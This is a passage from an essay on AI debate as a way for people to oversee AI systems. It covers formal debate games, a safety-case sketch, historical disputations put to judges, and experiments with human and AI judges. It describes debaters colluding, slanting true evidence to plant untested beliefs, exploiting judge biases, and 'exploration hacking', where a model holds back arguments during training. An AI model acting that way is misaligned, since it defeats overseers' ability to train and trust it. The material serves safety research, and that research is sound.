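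In the second result, Bob's workload rises steeply with the number of claims in each round. One factor in the formula is about 500 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her arguments into small groups. The proof also constructs Bob using a procedure that requires the true answers and that nobody could run in practice. A good estimator therefore exists, but training would have to find it another way.

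### Stable arguments

The "right kind of argument" is one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small errors in individual claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

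Suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug find it effective, citing 66 of 99. She would lose that majority only if at least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, were unsound, so ρ is about 4. Now suppose she offers a chain of 99 steps in which a single bad step ruins the conclusion. In that case ρ is 99.

Without stability, Bob could be badly wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each of the claims below it. An honest Alice would then earn very little for correcting him. The game therefore lets her lose when she has no stable argument, which means rejecting some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. That is a reasonable choice for a safety method, but it could exclude many true answers, including mathematical ones, because proofs are usually chains in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs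 for mathematical claims and save debate for subjects such as empirical science, where many separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and are now co-authors.

### Checking at random

The same three worked with Brown-Cohen on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which presents a simpler game where Bob doesn't estimate anything. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the smaller claims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of them at random and the debate moves on to it. After a fixed number of rounds, a person checks the remaining claim.

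With the 99 studies, if Alice is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 she cites must be unsound, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one. If she cites only 50 studies, a single unsound one could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it might be only one in 50. Bob would therefore object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose even if all 50 studies were sound.

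For more complicated arguments, Bob can calculate how often to pick each claim so that his chance of hitting a false one is at least 1 in ρ. These chances multiply over several rounds. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, a false answer has at least a 1 in 64 chance of failing the final check, so running the debate 200 times would have a more than 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If each claim in every round had 99 parts, checking everything instead would involve 970,299 final claims.

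This improves on prover-estimator debate. The guarantee covers each question, while the earlier one covered only the average over many. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. In the earlier game, Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect the new game to be much easier to train for.

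They also proved that no game of this kind can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for individual verdicts. Delicate arguments therefore remain out of reach unless someone finds a different approach. Alice also still has to be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, which is hard when an expert's knowledge comes from long experience rather than from steps the expert could write down.

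Bob does little arguing in this game. He inspects the structure of Alice's case and then picks a claim at random, much as an auditor picks invoices. He doesn't need a clever objection, or even to know that Alice is wrong. The original hope was that a skilled opponent would find the flaw, but the theory's best guarantee so far comes from random inspection and a ban on fragile arguments.

### True statements that mislead

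All these games are designed to produce a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater may have many honest ways to reach that verdict, and can choose among them for its own reasons.

In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater proves that it is. But the debater also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks true evidence that points that way. The verdict is correct and nobody has lied, but the judge may leave with a belief about maintenance that nobody has tested.

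To study how much room a debater has to do this, Holland and colleagues used a version of the doubly-efficient debate game in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the opponent can challenge any of them. Honest estimates are never exact, so the game has to tolerate small errors, and a debater can shift every figure slightly in one direction with little risk of losing. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but together they can reveal a good deal. The amount of information grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, up to a limit. A debater who halves the shift can therefore send the same signal by using four times as many rounds.

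To remedy this, they suggest letting the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds as well as each single report. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so a steady slant becomes easier to see in the average. An average over 100 rounds can reveal a slant about a tenth the size of the smallest one that a check on a single report can reveal, although the judge then has more to check. This works against a constant slant in one direction, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a debater from choosing which true facts to mention, as in the bridge example.

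Their model measures how much a debate reveals about the side issue, not whether anyone comes to believe something false. A biased selection of evidence might mislead a careful judge less than they fear. But people who used debate to oversee an AI system would read many such arguments, and the training scores would measure only the verdicts.

### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

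The proofs described so far show that good strategies exist, but not that a system in training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies debaters who begin without knowing how the judge decides and have to work it out from successive verdicts.

One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. The first debater must choose between two answers and two supporting arguments, and has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the wrong argument. A good objection would expose the error. But suppose the second debater is trained only to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the first debater is always right and the second loses every round whatever it says, so a weak objection meets that standard as well as a strong one. The second debater makes a weak objection, so the first debater wins and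 keeps giving the wrong answer for ever.

Penalising the second debater only for losses it could have avoided solves this particular problem. Even then, in another example, opposed debaters can give the wrong answer in half the rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers should look further into cooperation. The drawback for oversight is that their cooperating debaters share the aim of giving correct answers, and debate is needed because nobody can be sure an AI system has that aim. Irving and colleagues had rejected shared rewards because the debaters could collude.

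Their result on faulty judges is more worrying. When a system learns from answers marked right or wrong, each marking error usually causes about one extra mistake. For debate, Lechner and colleagues can construct learning problems in which each wrong verdict causes as many extra mistakes as they choose. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm in real debates. But the earlier proofs assumed that the judge's final check was correct, and human judges make mistakes.

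### What a safety case would need

A company that wanted to rely on debate would have to show that all these conditions held at the same time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out what that would involve. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Irving, who had moved to the institute, co-wrote the paper.

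They chose a fairly easy setting. An AI company uses a system to carry out AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The system works for, say, twelve hours on a project that would take people a week or two, hands over something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The safety case has to establish four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
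- A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- The error rate stays low once the system is in use, because debate training continues.
- So few errors could not add up to a disaster.

The first claim fails if the system holds back during training. A model might avoid using a strong counterargument to keep it from people, and training cannot reward an argument the model never tries. Researchers call this exploration hacking. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

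The second claim requires both a game that obfuscated arguments can't win and stable arguments. When the team wrote the sketch, it had no evidence that the questions people care about would have stable arguments. The October 2026 game makes the first requirement easier to meet but keeps the second. Debaters might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. A respondent in a disputation would have distinguished the two senses, but a judge who sees only the last small claim may never notice the change. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate has no such check.

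The judges of the debates also have to be reliable. Random mistakes should roughly cancel out over a long period of training, but if the judges share a bias, training will teach the system to exploit it. UK AISI expects the judges' reliability to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. It suggests testing judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones, but good performance on these may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

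The fourth claim limits where debate could be used, since it holds only if a disaster would require many wrong actions rather than one. UK AISI thinks that condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous future systems. UK AISI itself judged that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques" and that researchers had little evidence of how well debate works in practice.

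## What happened when disputes were put to a judge

The proofs behind AI debate assume a judge who gets the final check right. University disputations usually ended without a ruling, so they offer little evidence about such judges. But a few famous disputes among Protestants, or between Protestants and Catholics, did go to an authority. The judges were two universities, a city council, an assembly of Swiss envoys, a university senate and a king. All of these disputes involved theology, even when the official subject was medicine or philosophy.

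### Leipzig, 1519

In the summer of 1519 Martin Luther and his Wittenberg colleague Andreas Karlstadt debated Johannes Eck, a theologian from Ingolstadt, in a castle at Leipzig. According to Universität Leipzig's *Die Leipziger Disputation im Jahre 1519*, Eck preferred Leipzig to Erfurt because its university and city council opposed the reformers. The theology faculty and the Bishop of Merseburg still opposed holding the debate there, but Duke George of Saxony overruled them. He told the bishop that people had often disputed about the Trinity and other articles of faith at Leipzig without harm, and that they could surely also discuss whether a soul flies to heaven when a penny rings in the collecting bowl.

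The three disputants signed an agreement in stages, the text of which is printed in Sächsisches Staatsarchiv's *Vertrag zur Leipziger Disputation vom 26. Juni, 4. und 14. Juli 1519*. Under its terms, Eck attacked Karlstadt's theses one day and defended his own the next, alternating until the end. They agreed in writing each evening which theses would come up the next day. Each man therefore had to defend as well as attack, unlike students in an ordinary disputation.

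Karlstadt insisted that notaries take down every word. Eck thought this encouraged people to read out prepared texts and wanted free speech in the "Italian" manner, but he did not get his way. Four notaries recorded the arguments, and each side was to receive a copy. Neither side could print the record until both had agreed on a judge and the judge's decision was public. This was sensible, since a judge who had already read one side's pamphlet about its victory would come to the record with a preconception.

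The disputants named the judges only on 14 July, when the arguing was over. The University of Erfurt would decide between Eck and Karlstadt, and the universities of Erfurt and Paris would together decide between Eck and Luther. Luther refused to let the record go to the papal court. The agreement excluded Erfurt's Augustinian and Dominican friars from the judging; Luther was an Augustinian, and some of his fiercest critics were Dominicans. Duke George was to decide whether anyone besides the doctors of theology and canon law should take part.

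Neither the University of Erfurt nor the University of Paris decided who had won at Leipzig, though no other judges in these cases seemed as well suited. They were outside experts, they would work from a written record, and the parties had removed the most obvious conflicts of interest. Erfurt declined to give a ruling. In April 1521 the Paris theologians instead condemned about a hundred statements from Luther's books, three months after the pope had excommunicated him.

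The ban on printing failed too. bavarikon's *Bericht über die Leipziger Disputation 1519* describes an eyewitness account published in Erfurt that year, and printers in Erfurt and Paris issued texts of the disputation. Both sides believed they had won.

Eck did make one argument that mattered, when he tried to associate Luther with Jan Hus, the Bohemian reformer whom a church council had sent to the stake a century earlier. Luther answered that some of Hus's ideas were not heretical, which meant that the council had been wrong about them. This admission was important for Eck because until then Luther had appealed from the pope to a council. Melanchthon reported on the debate to his friend Johannes Oecolampadius in *Epistola de Lipsica disputatione*, but he was hardly a neutral witness, since he had sat behind Luther and passed him notes.

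Eck drove Luther to the conclusion that church councils could err, which most churchmen considered absurd. Forcing an opponent into such a conclusion would normally have won a disputation, but Luther accepted it. A judge who believed that councils could not err would have stopped there and found for Eck, while one who was unsure would have learned exactly what the two men disagreed about, but not which of them was right.

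### Zurich, January 1523

Huldrych Zwingli, a preacher in Zurich, had attacked compulsory fasting, clerical celibacy and other practices that he could not find in the Bible. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Zwingli's 67 Articles*, the pope told the city council to dismiss him and expel him quietly. Instead, the council called a meeting between him and representatives of the church. The council acted as judge even though it already supported Zwingli.

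They met on 29 January 1523. Johannes Fabri, who represented the Bishop of Constance, had prepared for a private discussion. The council ruled the same day. CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, quotes it as telling Zwingli to go on preaching "until he was better informed". The council also warned the other preachers in its territory to preach only what they could establish from scripture.

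The wording treated Zwingli as a respondent. He could continue because nobody had refuted him, and the burden of proof stayed with his critics. By making scripture the test, the council had also rejected his opponents' view that the church had authority to interpret scripture and to require things that scripture did not mention. Fabri would therefore have had trouble winning on fasting or celibacy, however well he argued.

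The councillors were laymen with no special expertise in theology. They could at least follow the Zurich debates, which were in German rather than the Latin used at Leipzig.

It is hard to know how good the arguments were. Erhard Hegenwald published an account of the meeting, and Fabri issued a rival one on 10 March. Seven Zurichers then published a reply, whose title means "plucking the vulture", accusing Fabri of lying and of claiming other men's speeches as his own. The same difficulty affects religious disputations elsewhere. In *Dayes of Gall and Wormwood*, a study of English public disputations between 1558 and 1626, Rodda (2012) finds that the surviving sources are mostly printed accounts, usually compiled by a disputant eager to claim victory.

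The arguments probably did little to sway the council, which had backed Zwingli beforehand and decided in less than a day. Still, the council took a risk by letting him face a learned opponent in public. If Fabri had humiliated him, the council would have found it more awkward to rule as it did.

### Baden, 1526

Eck next tried to get the Swiss as a whole to deal with Zwingli. In August 1524 he asked the Diet, the assembly of envoys from the Swiss cantons, to arrange a disputation. The Swiss church journal SKZ (2026) reports that the Diet discussed his request several times before it agreed. The disputation opened in the town church at Baden in May 1526 and lasted until early June. Historians know the names of more than 200 people who followed the proceedings.

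Zwingli did not attend, because Zurich would not let him go. The city objected that Baden was not neutral ground, that the chairmen were biased and that nobody could guarantee his safety. Zwingli also expected to lose whatever the arguments, since most of the cantons were Catholic. Oecolampadius, who had received Melanchthon's report from Leipzig and now taught at Basel, spoke in his place.

Historians disagree about whether the four chairmen were evenly divided. Ruth Wiederkehr writes in SKZ that each side supplied two, while Martin Bürgin says in an interview in the same issue that all four held to the old faith. If Bürgin is right, the Zurich complaint is much stronger. But an even split among the chairmen would not have changed the balance among the cantons, and it was the cantons that acted on the result.

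Eck wrote the seven theses for debate. They covered Christ's presence in the sacrament, the sacrifice of the Mass, prayers to Mary and the saints, religious images, purgatory, original sin and baptism. Under the rules, any thesis that nobody contradicted counted as accepted. This was a stricter version of the convention under which Francke later lost points in his pamphlet disputes. The disputants spent nine of their sixteen days on the first thesis without settling it.

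The Baden disputation was well recorded. Gloning notes that the writers came from both parties and prepared a joint text every evening. All five writers' versions survive, with only small differences. CCEL's *The Swiss Diet and the Conference at Baden, 1526* adds that the official Catholic edition, which Thomas Murner published at Lucerne in 1527, agrees with the four versions kept at Zurich. The organisers did not allow anyone else to take notes or send letters, but Zwingli still got news, partly from Thomas Platter, who entered the town disguised as a poultry seller.

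The majority condemned Zwingli, confirmed the church's central role in interpreting scripture and kept the existing form of worship. Zwingli had predicted this result by counting cantons, and nine days of argument about the sacrament do not seem to have changed it. Schindler and Schneider-Lastin (2015), in *Die Badener Disputation von 1526*, the first critical edition of the record, describe the event as a failed attempt to isolate Zwingli and win Zurich back.

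Bern's council asked to see the accurate record, which might have helped undecided people make up their minds, but the Catholic cantons refused. The historian Mariano Delgado, also interviewed in SKZ, called this a serious mistake that helped drive Bern towards the reformers. Bern held its own disputation in January 1528. The bishops and most Catholics stayed away, the reformers won easily, and the council introduced the Reformation.

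Of these cases, Baden comes closest to the arrangement that AI debate requires, with experts arguing in front of people who know less. Stiftung Bruder Klaus' *Brief an die theologisch Verantwortlichen für die Badener DisputNation* (2026), an open letter about the disputation's anniversary, recommends the format because theologians argued and non-theologians claimed the competence to decide who was right. Delgado sees in Baden the old principle that everyone should discuss and decide what concerns everyone. That principle is a good reason to give lay people a vote on how they worship, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right about doctrines such as purgatory.

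### Utrecht, 1640–1642

The quarrel at Utrecht began with a medical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henricus Regius* reports that Regius, professor of medicine there, presided in 1640 over a disputation in support of William Harvey's theory that blood circulates. In Leiden that same year, the physician James Primrose published an attack on the theses, *Animadversiones in theses, quas pro circulatione sanguinis*. No authority ruled on the question, and their disagreement was confined to print.

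Regius also wanted to teach a new natural philosophy that owed a good deal to Descartes. He asked Descartes and Gisbertus Voetius, professor of theology and rector of the university, how to present it. Descartes recommended disputations, while Voetius at first recommended a book, perhaps to avoid a fight with colleagues. Regius took Descartes's advice and began a series of disputations in April 1641.

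In November he started another series, which openly attacked his colleagues' Aristotelian philosophy. On 8 December his student Henricus van Loon defended the thesis that the human mind and body are two separate substances joined in an "accidental" union. To a theologian this suggested that a human being is not really one thing, which made both the immortality of the soul and the resurrection of the body harder to explain. Descartes, who heard about the thesis too late to change it, replied that hardly anything was more likely to offend theologians.

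Voetius answered by the same means, adding a text to a disputation of his own on 23 and 24 December. In it he defended "substantial forms", the inner natures that Aristotelians used to explain why each kind of thing behaves as it does, and attacked the idea that the Earth moves. *The Crisis of Causality* (van Ruler, 1995) analyses the text at length. Descartes gave Regius arguments for a reply. One was that saying people think because they have a "thinking form" explains nothing. Another was that the arguments for substantial forms would apply equally well to a clock, which nobody believed had one.

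The reply appeared on 16 February 1642. In March the university forbade Regius to teach natural philosophy, in public or in private, and restricted him to traditional medicine. Its senate, with the town council's approval, also condemned Descartes's philosophy.

The judges were competent and had plenty to read. Regius had even reprinted all of Voetius's text with his reply, so anyone could compare them. But the judges were not independent. Voetius was both rector and a disputant, and according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Recht en religie*, he persuaded the senate to impose the ban.

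The senate gave the city its reasons. It said that the new philosophy conflicted with traditional teaching and was meant to overthrow its foundations. It warned that students who learned it would not understand the technical terms that famous authors and their other professors used, and that inexperienced young people might draw "false and absurd" conclusions from it that would harm other subjects, above all orthodox theology.

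These are fairly reasonable complaints about a curriculum. A student who had learned from Regius that substantial forms were useless would have struggled in Voetius's lectures. But the complaints do little to answer the point about the clock. Van Ruler shows that Voetius did have a philosophical objection: the new philosophy could not properly describe how God is related to nature. The senate's stated reasons, though, mostly concerned what would happen to teaching if people believed Regius, not whether he was right.

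The argument did influence the decision, but it hurt Regius. His published reply made the quarrel worse, and the ban came a month later. If he had answered less fully, or had followed Descartes's earlier advice to leave out substantial forms rather than deny them, he might have kept his lectures. According to Rozenberg Quarterly, the city soon made little effort to enforce the ban. Regius became rector in 1649 and again in 1662.

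### The expulsion of Christian Wolff, 1723

Christian Wolff had seen many religious quarrels as a schoolboy in Breslau and hoped to end them by finding a method that would prove the articles of faith. He taught mathematics at Halle from 1706 and extended his lectures to philosophy in 1709. The Pietist theologians soon became suspicious. *Kopf und Herz vereint zusammen* (Lüdke and Schmidt 2023) describes how the theologians sent trusted students to his lectures to take notes. The students gave themselves away by standing up to pray as they came in, and sat so far from Wolff that they could hardly hear him.

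The conflict came into the open in 1721, when Wolff handed over the office of prorector to the theologian Joachim Lange. In his speech, Wolff praised the Chinese for a moral teaching that worked well without help from theologians. Francke, as dean, asked for the text two days later. Wolff refused, but said he would publish it. The university then complained to the court in Berlin, and a minister's order calmed the dispute for a while.

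A former pupil, Daniel Strähler, reopened the dispute with the first volume of a planned five-volume refutation. This time the government forbade the professors to mention the matter in their lectures, on pain of losing part of their salaries, but anyone with a well-founded complaint against a colleague could still take it directly to the king's court. The Pietists had already used the king's help to win a conflict with Christian Thomasius.

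The theologians divided Wolff's books among themselves and searched them for errors. Lange took the metaphysics and mainly accused Wolff of determinism. Wolff had adopted Leibniz's theory that God arranged mind and body in advance to run in harmony. Lange argued that this made every human act necessary, which would leave no free will and put an end to morality and religion.

This was a serious objection, and well suited to a disputation. Leibniz had already answered a similar one by distinguishing two senses of "necessary". An opponent could have pressed Wolff on whether that distinction preserved free will. Wolff and Lange argued about it at length in print, but mostly after the king had decided.

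King Frederick William I was not competent in metaphysics, and his trust in Francke made him partial. After a final petition from Francke, the king wrote that he had not known Wolff was so godless. He ordered Wolff to leave Halle within 48 hours or hang. His ministers tried to soften the order but failed. Francke saw the outcome as a judgement of God.

In a well-known anecdote, courtiers swayed the king by telling him that, on Wolff's theory, a soldier who deserted could not help it. Lüdke and Schmidt's volume gives the story in the words of August Hermann Niemeyer, who was born about thirty years after the event. The story fits a king who cared so much for his soldiers, but nobody can confirm it because important parts of the correspondence are lost. Historians also disagree about whether he acted on impulse. If the story is true, the king responded to an argument, but he heard it from only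 one side and in its crudest form.

Wolff moved to Marburg, where the ruler appointed him even though Wolff was a Lutheran and the university's statutes required professors to be Calvinists. The king later regretted expelling him. In 1736 a commission of Berlin clergymen examined Wolff's philosophy and cleared it of the charges, and the king ordered an end to the quarrel. The king's son, Frederick II, brought Wolff back to Halle in 1740 as the university's vice-chancellor.

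Wolff's return doesn't show that Lange's objection was wrong, though people often tell the story as a victory of truth over persecution. Giving Wolff only 48 hours' notice was certainly unfair, but the change of king explains the reversal at least as well as better arguments do. The old king had admired Francke, and the new one admired philosophers.

### Which rulings anyone can score

Most of these disputes have no ground truth against which to score the ruling.

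| Dispute | One claim at issue | What the authority did | Agreed answer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 1519 | Church councils can err about faith | Gave no ruling on the debate | None |
| Zurich, 1523 | Zwingli's preaching agrees with scripture | Let him continue | None |
| Baden, 1526 | The church decides how to interpret scripture | Upheld the claim | None |
| Utrecht, 1642 | The Earth moves | Condemned a philosophy that included it | It moves |
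| Halle, 1723 | Wolff's philosophy abolishes free will | Expelled Wolff, then cleared him | None |

Catholics and Protestants still disagree about the first three claims, and philosophers still disagree about free will. Anyone who judged the Zurich council's decision correct would mainly be expressing their own religious beliefs.

When two rulings contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the right answer is unknown. The majority at Baden upheld the Mass in 1526, and less than two years later the Bern council sided with the people who rejected it. At most one of them was right about whether the Mass is a sacrifice. Much the same is true of the Prussian crown's two opinions of Wolff, if it was answering the same question both times.

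The Utrecht senate can be scored on one point, the Earth's motion, and it took the wrong side. Voetius had listed belief in a moving Earth among the errors of the new philosophy. However, the senate condemned a whole body of teaching, and parts of it were false. Descartes denied that a vacuum was possible, for instance, and misidentified the quantity that stays constant in a collision. Counted as a single ruling, the condemnation was partly right and partly wrong. Scoring each doctrine separately would give a result that depends on how finely one divides them.

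The circulation of the blood would make a much better test. The claim is definite, physicians argued about it for decades, and Harvey was right. A historian could look for every disputation on the subject between 1628, when Harvey published his theory, and about 1670. For each one, the historian would need to know which side the respondent defended, who presided, whether anyone ruled on the question, and what that person had thought beforehand. Nobody appears to have published such a count, or even a smaller series of cases for and against.

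A count of the printed theses could usefully show how quickly professors came round to Harvey's view. But the theses don't record how the sessions went, so the count would measure only what professors believed when they wrote them.

Some of the theses would also be hard to classify as right or wrong. Descartes agreed with Harvey that blood circulates, but thought it moved because the heart heated it and made it expand. Harvey correctly held that the heart drives blood by contracting, so a respondent who defended Descartes's version was only partly right. Motives also make the evidence harder to interpret. Petrescu, who studied how professors at Leuven received Descartes's account of the heartbeat, finds that theological concerns lay behind their arguments about physiology.

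Disputation may still have helped to spread Harvey's theory. But at Leiden, Franciscus Sylvius and Johannes Walaeus also studied the circulation of the blood through demonstrations and experiments, which gave people evidence beyond syllogisms. The surviving theses are not enough to separate the effect of disputation on the eventual agreement from the effect of this experimental work.

### Why five famous cases cannot measure reliability

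Only one of the five disputes can be scored, and only in part, so there is no success rate to calculate. Even if everyone agreed on the right answers and the judges had been right all five times, the result could be luck. A judge who tossed a coin would get five yes-or-no questions right one time in 32, and historians have hundreds of disputes to choose from, so a few such runs would turn up by chance.

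These disputes are also famous because of how they turned out. People remember Leipzig because Luther broke with Rome, and Wolff's expulsion because he came back in triumph. If a town council in 1540 listened to two preachers, rejected the worse argument and heard no more about it, hardly anyone would have written about it. So the well-known cases probably include too many in which the losing side refused to accept the ruling. This may make judges look worse than they were, but nobody knows by how much.

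The most serious gap is that nobody knows what the same judges would have decided without the debate. Modern experimenters can find out by showing the debate to some judges and not to others. In the historical cases, one can only guess from what the judge had done before. Zurich's council had already protected Zwingli, most of the cantons at Baden were Catholic, and the rector at Utrecht was a party to the quarrel. In all three places, an informed observer would have predicted the ruling before the debate began.

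Bias probably led some of these judges to ignore arguments, but the parties also had a good deal of control over where a dispute took place. Eck chose Leipzig because he expected sympathy there. Zurich wanted each canton to hold its own disputation, which suited reformers who were strong in particular cities. Catholics mostly stayed away from Bern, and Delgado has the impression that after Baden their side lost interest in further disputations. When people attend only the debates they expect to win, the rulings will match the judges' earlier opinions even if some of those judges would have listened to a good argument from the other side.

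## Experiments on whether two-sided argument helps a judge

An experimenter can make the comparison that is missing for Zurich and Baden by giving some judges a two-sided argument and other judges something else, then counting how many in each group get the right answer. Psychologists and lawyers have run such experiments on human advocates since the early 1970s, and AI researchers now run them on language models. Two-sided argument helped in some experiments and made no difference or did harm in others.

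### Partisan lawyers and neutral lawyers

In British and American courts, each side calls its own witnesses and questions the other side's, while the judge mostly listens. In much of continental Europe, the judge questions the witnesses, working from a file on the case, and the lawyers add a few questions at the end. People have argued for more than a century about which procedure better finds the truth. Damaska pointed out in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that real trials can't settle the matter, because there is no ground truth to check verdicts against. Researchers therefore use invented cases.

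In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students played lawyers in a fictional case about a tavern fight. Zemp knocks his friend Adams to the floor and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only question is whether Adams acted in justified self-defence. Half of the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict.

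The students spent points, which they were trying to save, on facts about the fight, and each fact cost more than the last. The experimenters controlled what share of those facts helped the student's side. The table gives the average number of facts each student bought.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Partisan facing a partisan | Neutral facing a neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
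| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Students acting as partisan lawyers investigated significantly harder than those acting as neutral lawyers only when most of the evidence was against their clients. The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the neutral students passed on favorable and unfavorable facts in nearly the proportion they had found them.

Competition made the lawyer with the weaker case work harder, but it also made the case look closer than it was. That lawyer bought 27.5 facts, of which about 7 helped the weaker side. The opposing lawyer bought 17, of which about 13 helped the stronger side. If each presented only the helpful facts, about 35 per cent of what the judge heard would favour the weaker side, although the true share was 25 per cent.

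That distortion may help a judge who has already made up his mind, but an unbiased judge gains nothing from hearing the weaker case exaggerated. In 1972 the same three researchers had given some of their mock judges a reason to expect guilt before the evidence began. This expectation mattered less when two opposed lawyers presented the facts than when one person presented them all.

The 1973 experiment measured what reached the judge but not whether the judge decided correctly. Its neutral condition also differed a good deal from a continental trial, since it used two helpful lawyers and no judge who asked the questions. The experiment is good evidence about how advocates behave but weaker evidence about which courts get more cases right.

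### What the opponent knows

The parties to a dispute usually know more about it than the judge, but the judge is neutral. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model this trade-off mathematically in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. In their model, an adversarial court uses the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator averages a sample of the evidence.

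Suppose five witnesses put a car's speed at 40, 50, 52, 54 and 60 kilometres an hour. Opposing lawyers would call the witnesses who said 40 and 60, and a judge who split the difference would settle on 50. A neutral investigator who averaged all five estimates would get 51.2. If the last witness is unreliable and says 90, the judge's figure rises to 65 while the investigator's rises only to 57.2, so extreme evidence distorts the adversarial result more. However, the parties may find evidence that a neutral investigator would miss, and Kobayashi and Froeb concluded that neither procedure is always better.

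Block, Parker and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (first published in 2000) compared how well the two procedures revealed a fact that one party wanted to hide. Inquisitorial questioning by a neutral judge worked better when the opposing party had no inkling of the fact, but the adversarial procedure worked better when that party had some idea of it, presumably because they knew what to ask about. A debater who faces an obfuscated argument lacks that knowledge.

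In *Nothing but the Truth?* (2008), Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins studied competing experts who could lie to a mock juror. Game theory suggested that the juror would learn nothing useful from them. In the experiments, competition alone made the experts honest enough for jurors to make better decisions. Jurors improved further when the experts faced a penalty for lying, risked having their statements checked, or could exchange reasons.

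Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably choose adversarial over inquisitorial procedure, whichever system their own country uses. This preference suggests that losers will accept adversarial verdicts, but it isn't evidence that the verdicts are right. *The Adversarial Bias*, a 2025 article in a law and social science review, suggests that playing an adversarial role pulls people's own beliefs and reading of the evidence towards the side they represent. Locke feared that disputation would affect students in a similar way.

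### Debates about a story the judge couldn't read

An experiment on AI debate needs debaters who know more than the judge. For several years, the easiest way to arrange this was to give the debaters a text the judge couldn't see. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes the usual set-up, in which the debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge can't read the story, but the debaters can show the judge quotations certified as genuine.

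Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that has an even chance of being wrong. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training by human feedback, where a person rates a single AI answer without hearing an opposing argument. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

In the first of these experiments, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about the stories. Julian Michael and colleagues found the opposite in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives Michael's explanations for the difference. His judges decided when the debate ended and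 could question the debaters. Unlike Parrish's judges, his could not read the story.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly with the help of AI debaters and 60 per cent without it. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as supporters of AI debate had hoped. But *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a larger study the same year by a Google DeepMind team under Zachary Kenton, included mathematics, coding and logic questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

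Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage that may not carry over to other work. Suppose the question is whether a captain knew that his engine was faulty. If one debater quotes the line in which the mechanic tells him so, the judge learns the answer without needing any skill at evaluating arguments. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer would have left that line out. But a person overseeing an advanced AI system may see all of its work and still not understand it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

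Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the adviser must defend a false answer half the time and nobody is there to object. In a debate with assigned answers, one side always argues for the truth. A fairer comparison lets the adviser choose the answer he believes.

### People reading AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on the judges' lack of knowledge rather than hiding information from them. They picked ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

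The judges were 507 people recruited online. About half began with a true general belief about the subject and the other half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also misjudge a claim about how the American government treated them in the 1970s. Each person chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. Some then discussed the question in a group.

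| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
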